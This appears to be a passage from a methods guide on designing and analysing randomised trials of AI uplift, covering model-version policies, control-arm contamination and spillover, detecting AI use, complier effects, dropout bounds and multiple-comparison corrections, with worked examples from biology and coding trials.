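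If an update reaches the whole AI arm on the same day, the comparison with the control arm stays fair, but the trial now estimates the effect of a changing system. Paskov and colleagues regard an update that reaches only some participants as more serious, because people in one arm are then receiving different treatments. That may be slightly too strong. Chance still decided who got an assistant at all, so the difference between the arms is a fair estimate of the average effect of the versions people received:

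τ = Σ s_v τ_v

Here s_v is the share of the AI arm using version *v*, and τ_v is the uplift among those people. An uneven update does bias comparisons between versions. If paying subscribers get the new version first, and the keenest trainees are the ones who subscribe, the new version will look better than it is.

Success rates are a poor way to detect an update. In the earlier example, trainees with the assistant succeeded 60% of the time before an update and 40% after it. If the control arm stays at 30%, uplift falls from 30 points to 10. With 50 trainees per arm before the update and another 50 per arm after it, the margin of error on that 20-point fall is about 26 points, so the team could easily mistake even this large a change for chance.

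### Choosing a policy on versions

| Policy | What the trial estimates | When it suits | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pinned snapshot (one version throughout) | The effect of that version | Someone is deciding about one model | Filters and tools may still change |
| Planned switch | The effect of each version and the difference between them | The team wants to know what an update adds | Practice can look like a better model |
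| Whatever is current | The effect of access to the service between two dates, updates included | An employer is about to subscribe | Nobody can repeat the trial or credit one version |

Keeping a commercial model fixed requires the provider's help. Experts in the Paskov interviews wanted providers to guarantee a fixed version for the length of a study, to label versions of the whole system as well as the model, and to offer snapshots through secure research environments. A small university team can't insist on any of this. It can instead download an open-weight model and run it on its own computers, but that may not be the model the decision is about.

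A planned switch works best if researchers randomise it. Suppose the whole AI arm moves to a new model after three weeks, and uplift rises from 15 points to 22. The rise could come from the new model or from the trainees' three weeks of practice. If instead a random half of the AI arm switches and reaches 22 points, while the other half reaches 19 with the old model, then practice accounts for 4 points of the rise and the new model for 3.

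The biology trial by Hong and colleagues let participants in the AI arm use the current models from three companies. The trial began on 26 June 2025, and they gained GPT-5 on 7 August, for the last 12 of the 39 sessions, and Claude Opus 4.1 on 18 August, for the last five. Everyone in the AI arm got each model at the same time, so the comparison with the control arm remained fair.

The new models could not affect every task equally. Half of the AI arm had succeeded at cell culture within about 31 days, before either model became available. Participants could attempt RNA quantification only from session 23, so they had GPT-5 for 12 of the 17 sessions open to that task. If AI had helped much more with one of these tasks than the other, the difference might have been due to the task or to the models available at the time.

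*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* added Claude Opus 4 halfway through data collection. Only 11% of the 57 participants, about six people, used it. The study found no significant effect on the results, but with so few users this is weak evidence that the model made no difference. Those users also chose to try it, so they may have been more skilled or more stuck than the rest. Still, the model probably had little effect on the averages because so few people used it.

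In a trial that takes each participant one afternoon, researchers can largely avoid choosing a policy by running all the sessions in the same week.

### What to log every day

Under any of these policies, the team should be able to reconstruct what each participant had on each day. A daily log would contain:

- the model name and version identifier that came with each answer, with the time
- the system prompt, settings, tools and filters, as far as the team can see them
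- refusals, error messages, outages and usage limits
- the models each participant could use and the ones they did use
- the assistant's answers to a fixed set of test questions

The test questions can reveal changes that the provider doesn't announce. Suppose the team puts 100 accounting questions to the assistant every morning. If its score falls from 70% to 50%, one morning's test will usually show the drop. About one morning in 20 will produce a false alarm, so the team should repeat the test before acting on an apparent drop. The team should also use the same kind of account as the participants, because a test through the provider's API could miss a new filter in the ordinary app.

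The protocol should set out in advance what the team will do after a change. For example, the team might pause enrolment, or continue and report results from before and after the change separately.

### How AI reaches the control arm

Contamination and spillover reach the control arm by different routes, so an obstacle to one may do nothing about the other:

| Route | Example from the accounting trial | Type | Obstacle | What still gets through |
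|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search summaries | A trainee looks up a tax rule and reads the AI answer above the links | Contamination | A filter that removes the summaries | AI features the team hasn't heard of |
| Ordinary software | The spreadsheet offers to find duplicate payments | Contamination | Study computers with fixed software | Automatic updates |
| Personal phones | A trainee photographs the ledger and asks a chatbot | Contamination | Lockers, or phones supplied by the team | A second phone |
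| Use after hours | A trainee asks a chatbot at home how to spot false invoices | Contamination | A task that fits into one sitting | Anything, if the trial lasts for days |
| Shared notes | A trainee with AI saves its checklist in a shared folder | Spillover | Separate folders and logins | Paper and private messages |
| Colleagues | A trainee with AI passes on a tip at lunch | Spillover | Separate rooms, or whole offices in one arm | Friendships between offices |

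The table assumes an internet-only control arm. If control participants are allowed to follow their usual practice, their chatbot use is part of the comparison and doesn't count as contamination.

Contamination makes uplift look smaller if the AI improves performance. Spillover can bias the result in either direction. Tips from trainees with AI can help the control arm, which makes uplift look smaller. But those trainees might also ask colleagues without AI to check the assistant's work. If that leaves the colleagues less time for their own accounts, the control arm does worse and uplift looks larger.

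### Keeping AI out

Hong and colleagues supplied the laptops and phones that participants worked on, and used firewalls on the devices and the network to block every AI tool they knew about. The control arm could use search engines, textbooks, videos, image search, research databases and online courses. Participants could not use email, and they could read forums but not post, comment or vote on them, which kept them from getting live help from strangers.

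The AI arm was also restricted to models from the three chosen companies. The team blocked other models, such as Grok, and AI built into other products, such as Reddit Answers. This made the AI help more uniform.

The two arms worked in separate rooms. Participants said whether they preferred mornings or afternoons, and the team randomised people within each session, so both arms had people at both times of day. Researchers who separate arms by shift should also balance time of day, for example by swapping the arms' hours every week. If the AI arm always came in the morning and the control arm after lunch, a difference in alertness would look like uplift.

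Participants received an hourly wage and a bonus for completing the protocol, which apparently meant staying to the end rather than succeeding. This gave control participants little financial reason to cheat, but it may also have given everyone less reason to try hard.

These measures covered only four hours a day. Hong and colleagues told participants not to study the tasks at home and told the control arm not to use AI for help, but they had no firewall on participants' own laptops. A participant whose cells were dying could have asked a chatbot about them at home that evening.

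*LLM Novice Uplift* relied more on trust. It told control participants to use Google's "Web" tab, which leaves out AI summaries, so one forgotten click could expose someone to AI. The study's platform recorded every request to its own models but couldn't record requests made elsewhere. The study argues that most people doing the written tasks had little reason to cheat because they were in-person staff on hourly pay with no performance bonus. That addresses the financial motive, but people also use chatbots because a task is hard or dull.

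The scores are better evidence that contamination was limited. On virology troubleshooting, control answers scored 5.1% and answers with AI scored 27.7%. If the control answers written without AI all scored zero, AI use on about 18% of control answers would account for the whole 5.1%. A higher rate is unlikely unless the control participants who cheated benefited less from AI than the AI arm did.

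### AI use by online participants

Teams that recruit online usually can't supply laptops or separate rooms. In *A Penny for Your Prompts*, Xu and Malkin (2026) recorded how people typed, copied and pasted while answering a survey about drones and privacy in July and August 2025. On Prolific, a recruitment site for academic research, 8% of 50 participants appeared to have used AI to write answers. On Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs, the figure was 83.7% of 49. With only 50 participants, the true Prolific figure could be anywhere from about 3% to 19%, but chance can't explain the gap between the two sites.

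The Mechanical Turk figure is probably a poor guide to ordinary people's behaviour. About 41% of those participants came from closely related internet addresses, which suggests that some were working together. In 2023, Veselovsky and colleagues estimated that 33% to 46% of Mechanical Turk workers used AI. They asked workers to summarise text, which chatbots do well, and detected AI by a different method, so comparing the two estimates doesn't show how fast AI use has grown.

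Neither figure estimates cheating in an uplift trial, because participants in Xu and Malkin's basic survey had not been told to avoid AI. When the researchers asked another 50 people on Prolific not to use it, they found no sign that anyone had. This is encouraging, but the difference between four people and none could easily be chance. A survey that pays $1.25 also gives people less reason to cheat than a trial with a $200 prize.

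Xu and Malkin tried disabling copy and paste for 51 people on Mechanical Turk. At least 27.5% still seemed to use AI, and 13.7% of the responses had no keystroke data, which suggests that people had switched off the blocking code. Also, 29.4% of the responses were useless, such as "yes" in reply to an open question. A control arm needs people who make an honest effort without AI. If a block replaces AI-written answers with careless ones, the control arm's score will be too low and uplift will look too large.

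The survey predates the wide release of AI agents that can operate a web browser. Xu and Malkin tested agents from Anthropic, Google and Perplexity separately and found that they often identified themselves as AI and declined to fill in a survey meant for people. A team shouldn't count on this, since a participant can choose an agent that does neither.

### Finding out who used AI

In an exit survey, Hong and colleagues asked the 76 control participants whether they had used an AI tool during the study. Sixty-five said never, two said once, two said occasionally (in no more than a quarter of sessions), and seven did not answer. Excluding the four who reported using AI did not change any of the trial's conclusions.

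The true number may well be higher. Read literally, the question covers any use of ChatGPT over eight weeks, and it would be surprising if 65 people, most of them undergraduates, had not used it in that time. They probably took the question to be about the laboratory tasks, but some may have chosen not to report their use. The question also didn't cover tips from people in the AI arm.

Even so, contamination can't have hidden a large effect on the core sequence of tasks. Only 5.2% of the AI arm completed it, and cheating by the control arm doesn't change that figure. If nobody in an uncontaminated control arm had completed the sequence, the uplift would still have been only 5.2 percentage points.

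**Amnesty periods.** Some of the experts Paskov and colleagues interviewed suggested letting participants admit violations after the study without penalty. Xu and Malkin did something similar by telling participants that their answer would not affect their pay. On Prolific, the recorded behaviour of five people across three groups suggested AI use, but all 150 participants denied it. On Mechanical Turk, 19 people in the basic survey admitted using AI, while the researchers suspected 41. Some of the 19 may have been clicking at random. An amnesty therefore can't measure contamination reliably, though it may reveal cheating that left no trace on a study computer.

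**Activity logs.** Monitoring software, which Hong and colleagues installed, can list the programs and websites each person used on a study device. The logs are easy to search for known AI sites, but this misses AI use on personal phones and any AI tools not on the search list.

For online participants, Xu and Malkin looked for people who copied text from the survey and pasted at least ten words from elsewhere, or who pasted something for every open question. One participant pasted the words "Ask ChatGPT", a label from the chatbot's screen, and deleted them before submitting. These rules miss anyone who photographs a question and retypes the answer, and they can wrongly flag someone who writes in a separate document.

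Simpler signals did worse. Counting how often people left the survey page classified 79.9% of them correctly, only slightly better than the 77% achieved by assuming that nobody used AI. Speed did not help either. Suspected AI users took a median of about ten minutes, compared with about six for the others, although this difference was not statistically significant.

**Screen recordings** show whether someone opened an AI tool and what they did with it. METR's recordings revealed a few breaches of its ban on AI. But large trials can produce too much video to watch in full. Recording every control-arm session in the biology trial would have produced nearly 12,000 hours. If researchers watched four randomly chosen sessions per person, they would have about a 20% chance of catching someone who cheated in two of their 39 sessions.

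**AI-text detectors** are a bad basis for accusing anyone of cheating. Xu and Malkin cite work that found them unusable or unreliable in realistic conditions, and short answers are even harder to classify. When cheating is rare, even a fairly good detector would flag many honest people. If five of 100 control participants cheat, and the detector catches 80% of cheats but wrongly flags 10% of honest people, it will flag four cheats and nine or ten honest participants. It may also flag people because they write fluently, and removing them would take some of the best writers out of the control arm.

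Human judgement has similar limits. Two raters in Xu and Malkin's study looked for AI-written responses. They accepted 11 responses whose recorded behaviour looked suspicious, and suspected six whose recorded behaviour did not. Nobody knew for certain which responses came from AI, so these disagreements don't show whether the raters or the behavioural data were right.

Several experts in the Paskov interviews favoured removing control participants who break the rules, but this can bias the result much as dropout does. Suppose that 30 of 100 control trainees would succeed without AI, and that ten of the other 70 secretly use a chatbot, which enables five of them to succeed. The control arm's success rate rises from 30% to 35%. Removing those ten leaves 30 successes among 90 people, or 33.3%, which is still too high because everyone removed would have failed without AI. Preventing AI use in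 the control arm is therefore more valuable than detecting it afterwards. Researchers should still record who used AI and how much, because any statistical correction depends on that information.

### When the outcome is what people learn

Some trials give people AI while they learn and then test them without it. *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) studied how software developers learned to use an unfamiliar programming library with or without an AI assistant. According to a summary of the trial in *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026), 52 developers took part, and those who had used AI scored 17% lower on the later test (p = 0.010).

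AI did not significantly reduce the time developers took. Anthropic's *How AI assistance impacts the formation of coding skills* (2026) repeats an observational estimate that AI can speed up some tasks by 80%, but the two results concern different work, and AI may speed people up less when they are learning a new library. Developers who handed the coding over to AI had the lowest scores, but they chose to work that way, so they may have been weaker or less interested to begin with.

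A trial of how AI affects learning has to keep AI from the control arm during the lesson and from both arms during the test. Suppose trainees who learn without AI score 60 on average and those who learn with it score 50. If a fifth of the control arm secretly learns with AI, its average falls to 58 and the gap shrinks from ten points to eight.

Cheating on the test can distort the result more. Suppose anyone who uses AI during the test scores 90. If a fifth of the AI arm keeps using it out of habit, while the control arm follows the rules, the AI arm's average rises to 58 and the gap shrinks to two points. The team would wrongly conclude that learning with AI does almost no harm. Preventing AI use is much easier during a supervised test on study computers, lasting perhaps half an hour, than during weeks of work.

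### Measuring spillover with two-stage randomisation

Researchers can measure how much help passes from person to person by randomising offices and then the trainees within them, as described earlier. Firewalls and logs can't show this. Researchers learn more if they also vary the share of trainees who get AI. In the accounting trial, they could randomly assign each office to give AI to none, a quarter, half or three quarters of its trainees.

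Let μ(a, s) be the average success rate of trainees in offices where a share *s* has AI, with *a* equal to 1 for trainees who have it and 0 for those who don't. The design gives three effects for each share:

Direct effect: μ(1, s) − μ(0, s)

Spillover onto people without AI: μ(0, s) − μ(0, 0)

Total effect: μ(1, s) − μ(0, 0)

The total effect is the sum of the other two. In this example, tips help trainees without AI but add nothing for those who already have it:

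| Share with AI | Success without AI | Success with AI | Direct effect | Spillover | Success across the office |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | – | – | – | 30% |
| A quarter | 33% | 50% | 17 points | 3 points | 37% |
| Half | 35% | 50% | 15 points | 5 points | 43% |
| Three quarters | 36% | 50% | 14 points | 6 points | 47% |

A team that gave AI to half the trainees in every office would find an uplift of 15 points, while a team that gave it to a quarter would find 17, even with the same assistant and the same kind of trainees. Both would underestimate the full uplift of 20 points because neither has an office without AI.

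The last column is useful to a firm that can't afford a licence for everyone. If it buys the assistant for a quarter of its trainees, it gains about 7 points across the office. This is more than a quarter of the 20-point uplift, which would be 5 points, because the trainees with AI help the others.

Two-stage trials need many participants because spillover is usually smaller than the effect of having AI oneself. To detect a rise from 30% to 35% among trainees without AI, the team would need about 1,370 such trainees in each of the two kinds of office being compared, and more still because trainees in the same office resemble each other. A large employer could manage this, but most research teams could not. In a smaller trial, researchers can ask control participants who helped them and with what, which shows how spillover occurs but not how large its effect is.

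The design assumes that tips don't travel between offices. If they do, trainees in the offices without AI will also perform better than they would have without the tips, and the estimated spillover will be too small. The averages also don't show which trainees have the assistant. If everyone in an office takes questions to the same trainee, giving her the assistant could have a larger effect than giving it to three of her colleagues.

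## Analysing the results

Suppose the accounting trial recruits 187 trainees per arm and its results match the earlier sample-size example. In the AI arm, 80% of trainees used the assistant and 46% of the whole arm succeeded. In the control arm, 10% used it and 32% of the whole arm succeeded. The estimated effect of AI depends on which trainees the team compares.

### Comparing everyone as assigned

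The intention-to-treat effect is 46% − 32% = 14 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from about 4 to 24. This analysis comes first because it keeps all trainees in the arms they were randomly assigned to. Trainees who ignored the assistant still count in the AI arm, and control trainees who used AI anyway still count in the control arm, so what people did after assignment can't make the two groups less alike.

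Dropping participants who broke the rules, which is called a per-protocol analysis, lets participants' own choices help decide who is in each group. Comparing everyone who used AI with everyone who didn't, whatever their arm, has the same problem.

Suppose AI raises the success rate of anyone who uses it by 20 percentage points. At each of two firms, 70% of trainees follow their assignment, 20% would never use AI and 10% would use it in either arm. Those who follow their assignment succeed 30% of the time without AI. At the first firm, the success rate without AI is 40% for trainees who never use it and 10% for those who always use it. At the second firm, these rates are 20% and 50%.

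| Comparison | Strong trainees avoid AI | Weak trainees avoid AI |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone as assigned | 14 points | 14 points |
| Rule-breakers dropped | 15 points | 25 points |
| Users against non-users | 12 points | 28 points |
| Complier effect | 20 points | 20 points |

At both firms, 46% of the AI arm and 32% of the control arm succeed. Dropping participants who broke the rules, or comparing AI users with non-users, underestimates the effect of AI at the first firm and overestimates it at the second.

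### Recovering the effect on people who use AI

Trainees who always or never use AI behave the same way in both arms, so on average they add nothing to the difference. The whole 14 points must come from the 70% who follow their assignment:

(0.46 − 0.32) / (0.80 − 0.10) = 0.14 / 0.70 = 0.20

This is the complier effect, with a confidence interval of about 6 to 34 points. Dividing by 0.7 increases the estimate and its margin of error by the same proportion, so it can't make an unclear result clear.

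As in an encouragement design, the assignment must affect success only by changing whether people use AI, and it must not discourage anyone from using it. No tips may pass between the arms, and the team must know how many people used AI. Unreported use and extra training both break these conditions:

| Problem | Calculation | Estimate (true effect: 20 points) |
|---|---|---|
| Half the cheats in the control arm deny it | 14 / (0.80 − 0.05) | 18.7 points |
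| Logs show only 70% of the AI arm using AI, because some trainees use private accounts | 14 / (0.70 − 0.10) | 23.3 points |
| The AI arm also gets a course that adds 3 points with or without AI | 17 / (0.80 − 0.10) | 24.3 points |

The intention-to-treat effect stays at 14 points when AI use is misreported, because it is calculated without the records of AI use. The course raises the effect to 17 points, which is the correct figure for AI and the course combined.

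### Copilot at three companies

*The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work* (Cui, Demirer and colleagues, 2025) analysed experiments in which take-up was far from complete. Microsoft, Accenture and an unnamed electronics manufacturer gave randomly chosen software developers early access to GitHub Copilot, which at the time mainly completed lines of code. The analysis covered 4,867 developers between 2022 and 2024. Its main outcome was the number of pull requests, which are code changes submitted for review.

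Microsoft emailed developers in the AI arm an invitation to use Copilot, and only 8.5% signed up in the first two weeks. Two reminders in February 2023 raised take-up to 42.5% within two weeks. In April, Microsoft ended the experiment early because developers in the control arm were asking for Copilot.

Over the first 29 weeks, offering Copilot raised pull requests at Microsoft by an estimated 3.9%, and the estimated complier effect was 22%. Neither estimate was statistically significant. Their ratio implies that, averaged over those weeks, the share of developers who had started using Copilot was only about 18 percentage points higher in the AI arm than in the control arm.

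To get a more precise estimate, Cui and colleagues also used later weeks and gave more weight to weeks when the arms differed most in Copilot use. Across the three companies, they found that Copilot raised pull requests by 26% among developers who took it up because of the experiment, with a 95% confidence interval from about 6% to 46%. Microsoft accounts for nearly two thirds of the weight in that average. If Copilot improved over time, the weight given to each week also affects which version of Copilot the result describes.

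They also compared users with non-users, looking at how each group's output changed over time:

| Company | Users against non-users | Random assignment |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 8% | 27% |
| Accenture | 53% | 18% |
| Electronics manufacturer | 2% | 54% |

The experimental estimates in the last column have margins of error of about 25, 37 and 84 percentage points, so chance could explain much of the gap between the columns. Still, the comparison of users in the first column was lower than the experimental estimate at two companies and higher at the third, so a company with only that comparison could not have known whether to adjust it up or down.

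The complier effect is the effect on people who used Copilot because they were offered it. Cui and colleagues suggest that these could be junior developers who still read every email and have the most to gain, or people who write little code and have less to gain. The analysis also counts developers as users from the first time they use Copilot, even if they stop a week later. This probably makes the estimated effect smaller.

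Accenture offered training to the AI arm only and asked managers to encourage Copilot use. The training was a voluntary online session about Copilot, so it probably did little for people who never used the tool. Accenture's result is therefore best read as the effect of Copilot with some training and encouragement.

A manager deciding whether to buy licences would normally want the effect of offering the tool (the intention-to-treat effect). But by January 2024, 76% of Microsoft's original AI arm and 64% of its control arm had tried Copilot, so an estimate from the early months would understate the later effect of offering it.

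### When people drop out

Accenture abandoned another experiment after layoffs affected 42% of the participants, and it had no data on who had used Copilot. With cautious assumptions about use, Cui and colleagues estimated a 39% fall in pull requests, with a margin of error of 72 percentage points. Including this experiment lowers the combined estimate from 26% to 21%.

Dropout is less of a problem when the team can count leaving as failing. If success means finding every error, a trainee who goes home early hasn't succeeded, so the team can record a failure and keep her in the analysis. This doesn't work for a written report marked out of 20, because there is no report to mark, and giving her zero would assume that her report would have been worthless.

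Researchers can instead calculate the highest and lowest uplift that the missing people could have produced. Lee bounds, a method from the economist David Lee, do this by removing people from the arm that lost fewer. Suppose ten trainees in each arm start a report. With AI, all ten finish and receive these marks:

6, 8, 9, 10, 11, 11, 12, 13, 14, 16

The people who finish in the AI arm average 11 marks. In the control arm, only eight finish, and they average 9, so the apparent uplift is 2 marks. But the AI arm's finishers probably include about two people who would have dropped out in the control arm, and nobody knows which two. If those two have the highest marks, removing them lowers the AI arm's average to 10 and the uplift to 1 mark. If they have the lowest marks, removing them raises the average to 12 and the uplift to 3 marks.

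The uplift is therefore between 1 and 3 marks for trainees who would finish whichever arm they were assigned to. These bounds assume that AI never causes anyone to leave who would have stayed without it. They also don't allow for chance, and doing so would widen the range considerably with so few people.

A team that doubts this assumption can set both missing marks to 0, then both to 20, the two extremes. The control arm's average is then between 7.2 and 11.2, and the uplift is between −0.2 and 3.8 marks. This range covers everyone who started, but it no longer rules out a small loss.

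Lee bounds also work for abandoned tasks. In the earlier example of a software firm, AI cut the time for submitted tasks by 10%, but programmers abandoned a tenth of those tasks when they couldn't use AI, so AI appeared to save no time. Removing the longest tenth of the tasks done with AI gives one bound, a 10% saving, and removing the shortest tenth gives the other, a 4% loss. The range includes the true saving but is too wide for a manager to tell whether AI helps.

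If both arms lose the same number of people, the two bounds are equal. This can be falsely reassuring, because the control arm may have lost people who were struggling while the AI arm lost people who found the chatbot annoying.

### When each person does many tasks

Suppose ten trainees do 100 accounts each, five always with AI and five always without it, and half the variation in times comes from differences between trainees. The 1,000 results then carry about as much information as 20 results from 20 different people.

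Randomising tasks within each person removes differences in general speed, but AI may still help some people more than others. A mixed model allows for this:

Y_ij = α + u_i + (τ + s_i)·AI_ij + v_j + ε_ij

Here Y_ij is trainee *i*'s time on task *j*, and AI_ij is 1 if she used AI and 0 if she didn't. The term u_i is how slow she is in general, v_j is how long the task usually takes, and ε_ij is the remaining variation. The average effect of AI is τ, and s_i is how much its effect on her differs from that average.

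Leaving out s_i makes the result look too precise. Suppose times vary from task to task with a standard deviation of 30 minutes, and the effect of AI varies from person to person with a standard deviation of 15 minutes:

| Design | Standard error without s_i | Standard error with s_i |
|---|---|---|
| 10 people, 100 tasks each | 1.9 minutes | 5.1 minutes |
| 10 people, 200 tasks each | 1.3 minutes | 4.9 minutes |
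| 20 people, 50 tasks each | 1.9 minutes | 3.9 minutes |

Doubling the tasks hardly helps, while spreading the same number of tasks over twice as many people helps a lot.

As a simpler alternative to the mixed model, the team can subtract each trainee's average time without AI from her average time with it, then analyse the ten differences. With so few people, this is often safer than a complicated model that may not fit.

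*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* reports roughly 400 written answers from ten people. For measures such as answer length, it describes a model with terms for person and question. The model could also include a separate AI effect for each person, but the researchers dropped that term when the model wouldn't fit. For the headline accuracy figure, the paper mentions only an adjustment "for variability". If that adjustment ignored differences in how much AI helped each person, the published interval is too narrow.

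Cui and colleagues faced a similar problem because Microsoft randomised some developers individually and others in teams. They calculated standard errors at the level at which each company assigned access, so a team of six didn't count as six independent assignments.

### Testing whether AI helps some people more

Suppose AI raises success by 20 points among experienced trainees and 10 points among inexperienced ones, each with a standard error of 7 points. The difference between the groups is 10 points with a standard error of about 10, and a gap at least that large would arise by chance about three times in ten if AI helped both groups equally. The results therefore don't show that AI helps only experienced trainees, even though only the effect in that group is statistically significant.

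The right way to check whether AI helps one subgroup more than another is to test the difference between the two effects, which statisticians call an interaction. The *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* advises researchers to name the subgroups in advance and test the interaction instead of testing each subgroup separately. Researchers must also define each subgroup by a characteristic that participants had before randomisation. "People who used AI a lot" is not a valid subgroup, because it has no counterpart in the control arm.

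Cui and colleagues write in their abstract that less experienced developers gained more from Copilot. At Microsoft, using Copilot raised pull requests by an estimated 39% for people with shorter service and 13% for the rest, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.21). The effect of being offered Copilot, whether or not people used it, differed more clearly between the two groups, at +15% and −5% (p < 0.005). That difference could partly reflect higher take-up among newer staff. It supports offering Copilot to newer developers first, but it is weaker evidence that Copilot helps them more once they use it.

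In METR's late-2025 trial of AI coding tools, returning developers saved 18% of their time and new recruits saved 4%. Judging by the two published confidence intervals, a gap that large would arise by chance about one time in three.

An analyst re-analysed the data METR released from this trial, looking for subgroups. Over the whole sample, AI saved 6% of developers' time. The analyst first tried using the gap between each developer's forecasts with and without AI, got odd results, and then tried splitting the tasks at different cut-offs. With a cut-off of 60 minutes, AI saved 12% of developers' time on tasks where they had expected a large saving and 5% on the others. The analyst chose this cut-off partly because higher ones tended to produce a bigger difference. The analyst did not give a margin of error.

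The analyst was open about all this and called the work exploratory. But the gap between 12% and 5% is not good evidence that developers can tell where AI will help. Even if AI had the same effect everywhere, a team that tested ten unrelated subgroups would have a 40% chance of finding at least one "significant" difference at the 5% level. Different cut-offs on the same forecasts overlap, so the risk here is lower, but still above 5%.

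The same re-analysis estimated a 25% saving for the developer AI helped most. With 57 developers, somebody will look exceptional by luck. The analyst used a mixed model, which reduces this problem but doesn't remove it, by pulling each developer's estimate towards the average.

The analyst also estimated that AI might save 20% if half of all work was missing from the trial and resembled the work in it that most favoured AI. METR had good reason to think that such work was missing, but the 20% estimate depends on those assumptions about tasks nobody observed.

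Forecasts would still make a good subgroup variable in a new trial, because developers make them before the coin toss. The team could commit in advance to one model, which adds two terms to the regression from METR's first trial:

log T_i = α + β·AI_i + γ·G_i + θ·(AI_i × G_i) + δ·log F_i + ε_i

T_i is still the time taken, F_i is still the forecast time without AI, and G_i is the saving the developer forecast. The interaction θ measures how the effect of AI changes as the forecast saving grows. This requires one test and no cut-off. The model should also include the person terms described above, since each developer does several tasks.

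### Ratios and headlines

The choice of ratio can change a trial's headline figure. The "4.16 times more accurate" in *LLM Novice Uplift* is an odds ratio. The same result can be expressed as a risk ratio of about 3.4 or a difference of 12 percentage points.

Odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. At 5%, the odds are 0.05 / 0.95 = 0.053, and at 17% they are 0.17 / 0.83 = 0.205. Dividing the second by the first gives an odds ratio of 3.9, which differs from 4.16 because the published percentages are rounded.

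The odds ratio is always further from 1 than the risk ratio, and the gap grows as success becomes more common. An odds ratio of 4 can describe very different results:

| Success without AI | Success with AI | Difference | Risk ratio | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 17.4% | 12.4 points | 3.5 | 4 |
| 30% | 63.2% | 33.2 points | 2.1 | 4 |
| 80% | 94.1% | 14.1 points | 1.2 | 4 |

Anyone who knows the success rate without AI, p₀, can convert an odds ratio (OR) into a risk ratio:

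RR = OR / (1 − p₀ + p₀ × OR)

The published interval for the odds ratio of 4.16 is 2.63 to 6.87. If the success rate without AI is 5%, this corresponds to a risk ratio between about 2.4 and 5.3. The uplift is still large, though the wording exaggerates it.

Odds ratios have the advantage of not depending on whether researchers count successes or failures. In the biology tests, the success rate rose from 5% to 17%, which is 3.4 times as high, while the failure rate fell from 95% to 83%, a cut of only about 13%. Both comparisons are correct, so a company and its critics could each report the one that suited them. The odds ratio is 3.9 for success and 1/3.9 for failure, so it describes the same change either way. Common statistical models for yes-or-no outcomes also produce odds ratios directly.

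Few readers think in odds, though, so a team that reports an odds ratio should label it as such and give the success rates beside it.

### Many outcomes and the GPT-4 biology trial

A trial that measures many outcomes has many chances to produce a false positive. The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the significance threshold by the number of tests. With ten tests, each p-value must fall below 0.005 instead of 0.05.

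This correction caused a dispute over one of the first large trials of AI and biological risk. In OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024), 50 biology experts and 50 students answered written questions about five stages of creating a biological threat. Half of each group could use only the internet, and the other half could also use GPT-4. The experts' version of GPT-4 didn't refuse dangerous questions. Graders who didn't know which arm an answer came from scored it for accuracy, completeness and innovation. The team also recorded how long participants took and how hard they found the tasks.

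GPT-4 raised accuracy on a 10-point scale by 0.88 points among experts and 0.25 among students. OpenAI reported that neither difference was statistically significant and described the uplift as mild at most.

Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor at New York University, objected that this conclusion depended on a Bonferroni correction mentioned in a footnote. The correction makes sense when researchers test many things with no particular hypothesis. Marcus argued that the obvious question here, from the start, was whether GPT-4 makes people more accurate, and that a single test of that question would have found a significant effect. Walsh (2024), in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, describes the correction as the critics' main objection.

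Marcus is right that a single question chosen in advance needs no correction for multiple comparisons. But OpenAI listed five outcomes for two groups of people and didn't name accuracy as the primary one. If accuracy became the main question only because it gave the most striking result, some correction was appropriate. Naming one primary outcome before the trial, as the *Principles* recommend, would have prevented most of the dispute.

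Marcus's other arguments are weaker. Experts with GPT-4 did better on all five tasks, and he compares this with flipping five coins and getting tails every time, which has a 1 in 32 chance. That figure applies only if the results are independent, but the same experts did all five tasks, so a few able people in the GPT-4 arm could have raised its score on every task.

Marcus also points out that four of the 25 experts with GPT-4 reached a high score on one task, compared with one of the 25 without it. If those five experts would have reached that score with or without GPT-4, random assignment would still put at least four of them in the same arm about 35% of the time. This result was also picked from several. Marcus called for a larger trial with a single pre-registered test, which would have been the right next step.

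With 25 people per arm, a test at the 0.05 threshold has 80% power only if the true effect is at least about 0.8 standard deviations. Correcting for ten tests lowers the threshold to 0.005 and raises this minimum effect to about one standard deviation. OpenAI acknowledged that its trial could detect only very large effects.

Researchers who do need to test several outcomes have less severe options. Suppose five outcomes have p-values of 0.004, 0.012, 0.020, 0.030 and 0.200:

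| Method | What it limits | Outcomes that count as significant |
|---|---|---|
| No correction | The risk of a false alarm in each test | 4 |
| Bonferroni | The risk of any false alarm | 1 |
| Holm | The risk of any false alarm | 2 |
| Benjamini–Hochberg | The expected share of findings that are false | 4 |

Holm's method tests the smallest p-value against the Bonferroni threshold and relaxes the threshold for each larger one. It gives the same protection as Bonferroni and never finds fewer effects, so there is little reason to use Bonferroni. The Benjamini–Hochberg method is better for a long list of exploratory outcomes, where researchers can accept a few false findings. *LLM Novice Uplift* used it for the measures of how participants wrote.

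The Copilot experiments also had several outcomes. In *The Effects of Generative AI on High Skilled Work*, Peng (2024) listed four as primary: pull requests, commits (smaller saved changes), builds and the build success rate. Peng registered the experiments in October 2024, after they had ended, so readers can't confirm that the team chose pull requests in advance. The 26% increase in pull requests has a p-value of about 0.011, which just passes a Bonferroni correction for four tests, so it remains significant even if the team chose pull requests from these four outcomes afterwards.

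### Reading a null result

To interpret a null result, researchers compare its confidence interval with the limit on uplift that they set in advance. Suppose that limit is 10 percentage points in the accounting trial:

| 95% confidence interval | Conclusion |
|---|---|
| −3 to 5 points | Any uplift is below the limit |
| −8 to 24 points | The trial can't tell |
| 2 to 8 points | AI helps, but by less than the limit |
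| 4 to 26 points | AI helps, perhaps by more than the limit |

If the worry is too much uplift, only the first and third results are reassuring. A summary that reports only significance would not show this, because it would report the first two results as the same and the last two as the same.

A team can show that AI makes no important difference in either direction if the whole interval for the effect lies between −10 and 10 points. Marcus is right that nobody can prove a null hypothesis, in that no trial can show an effect of exactly zero.

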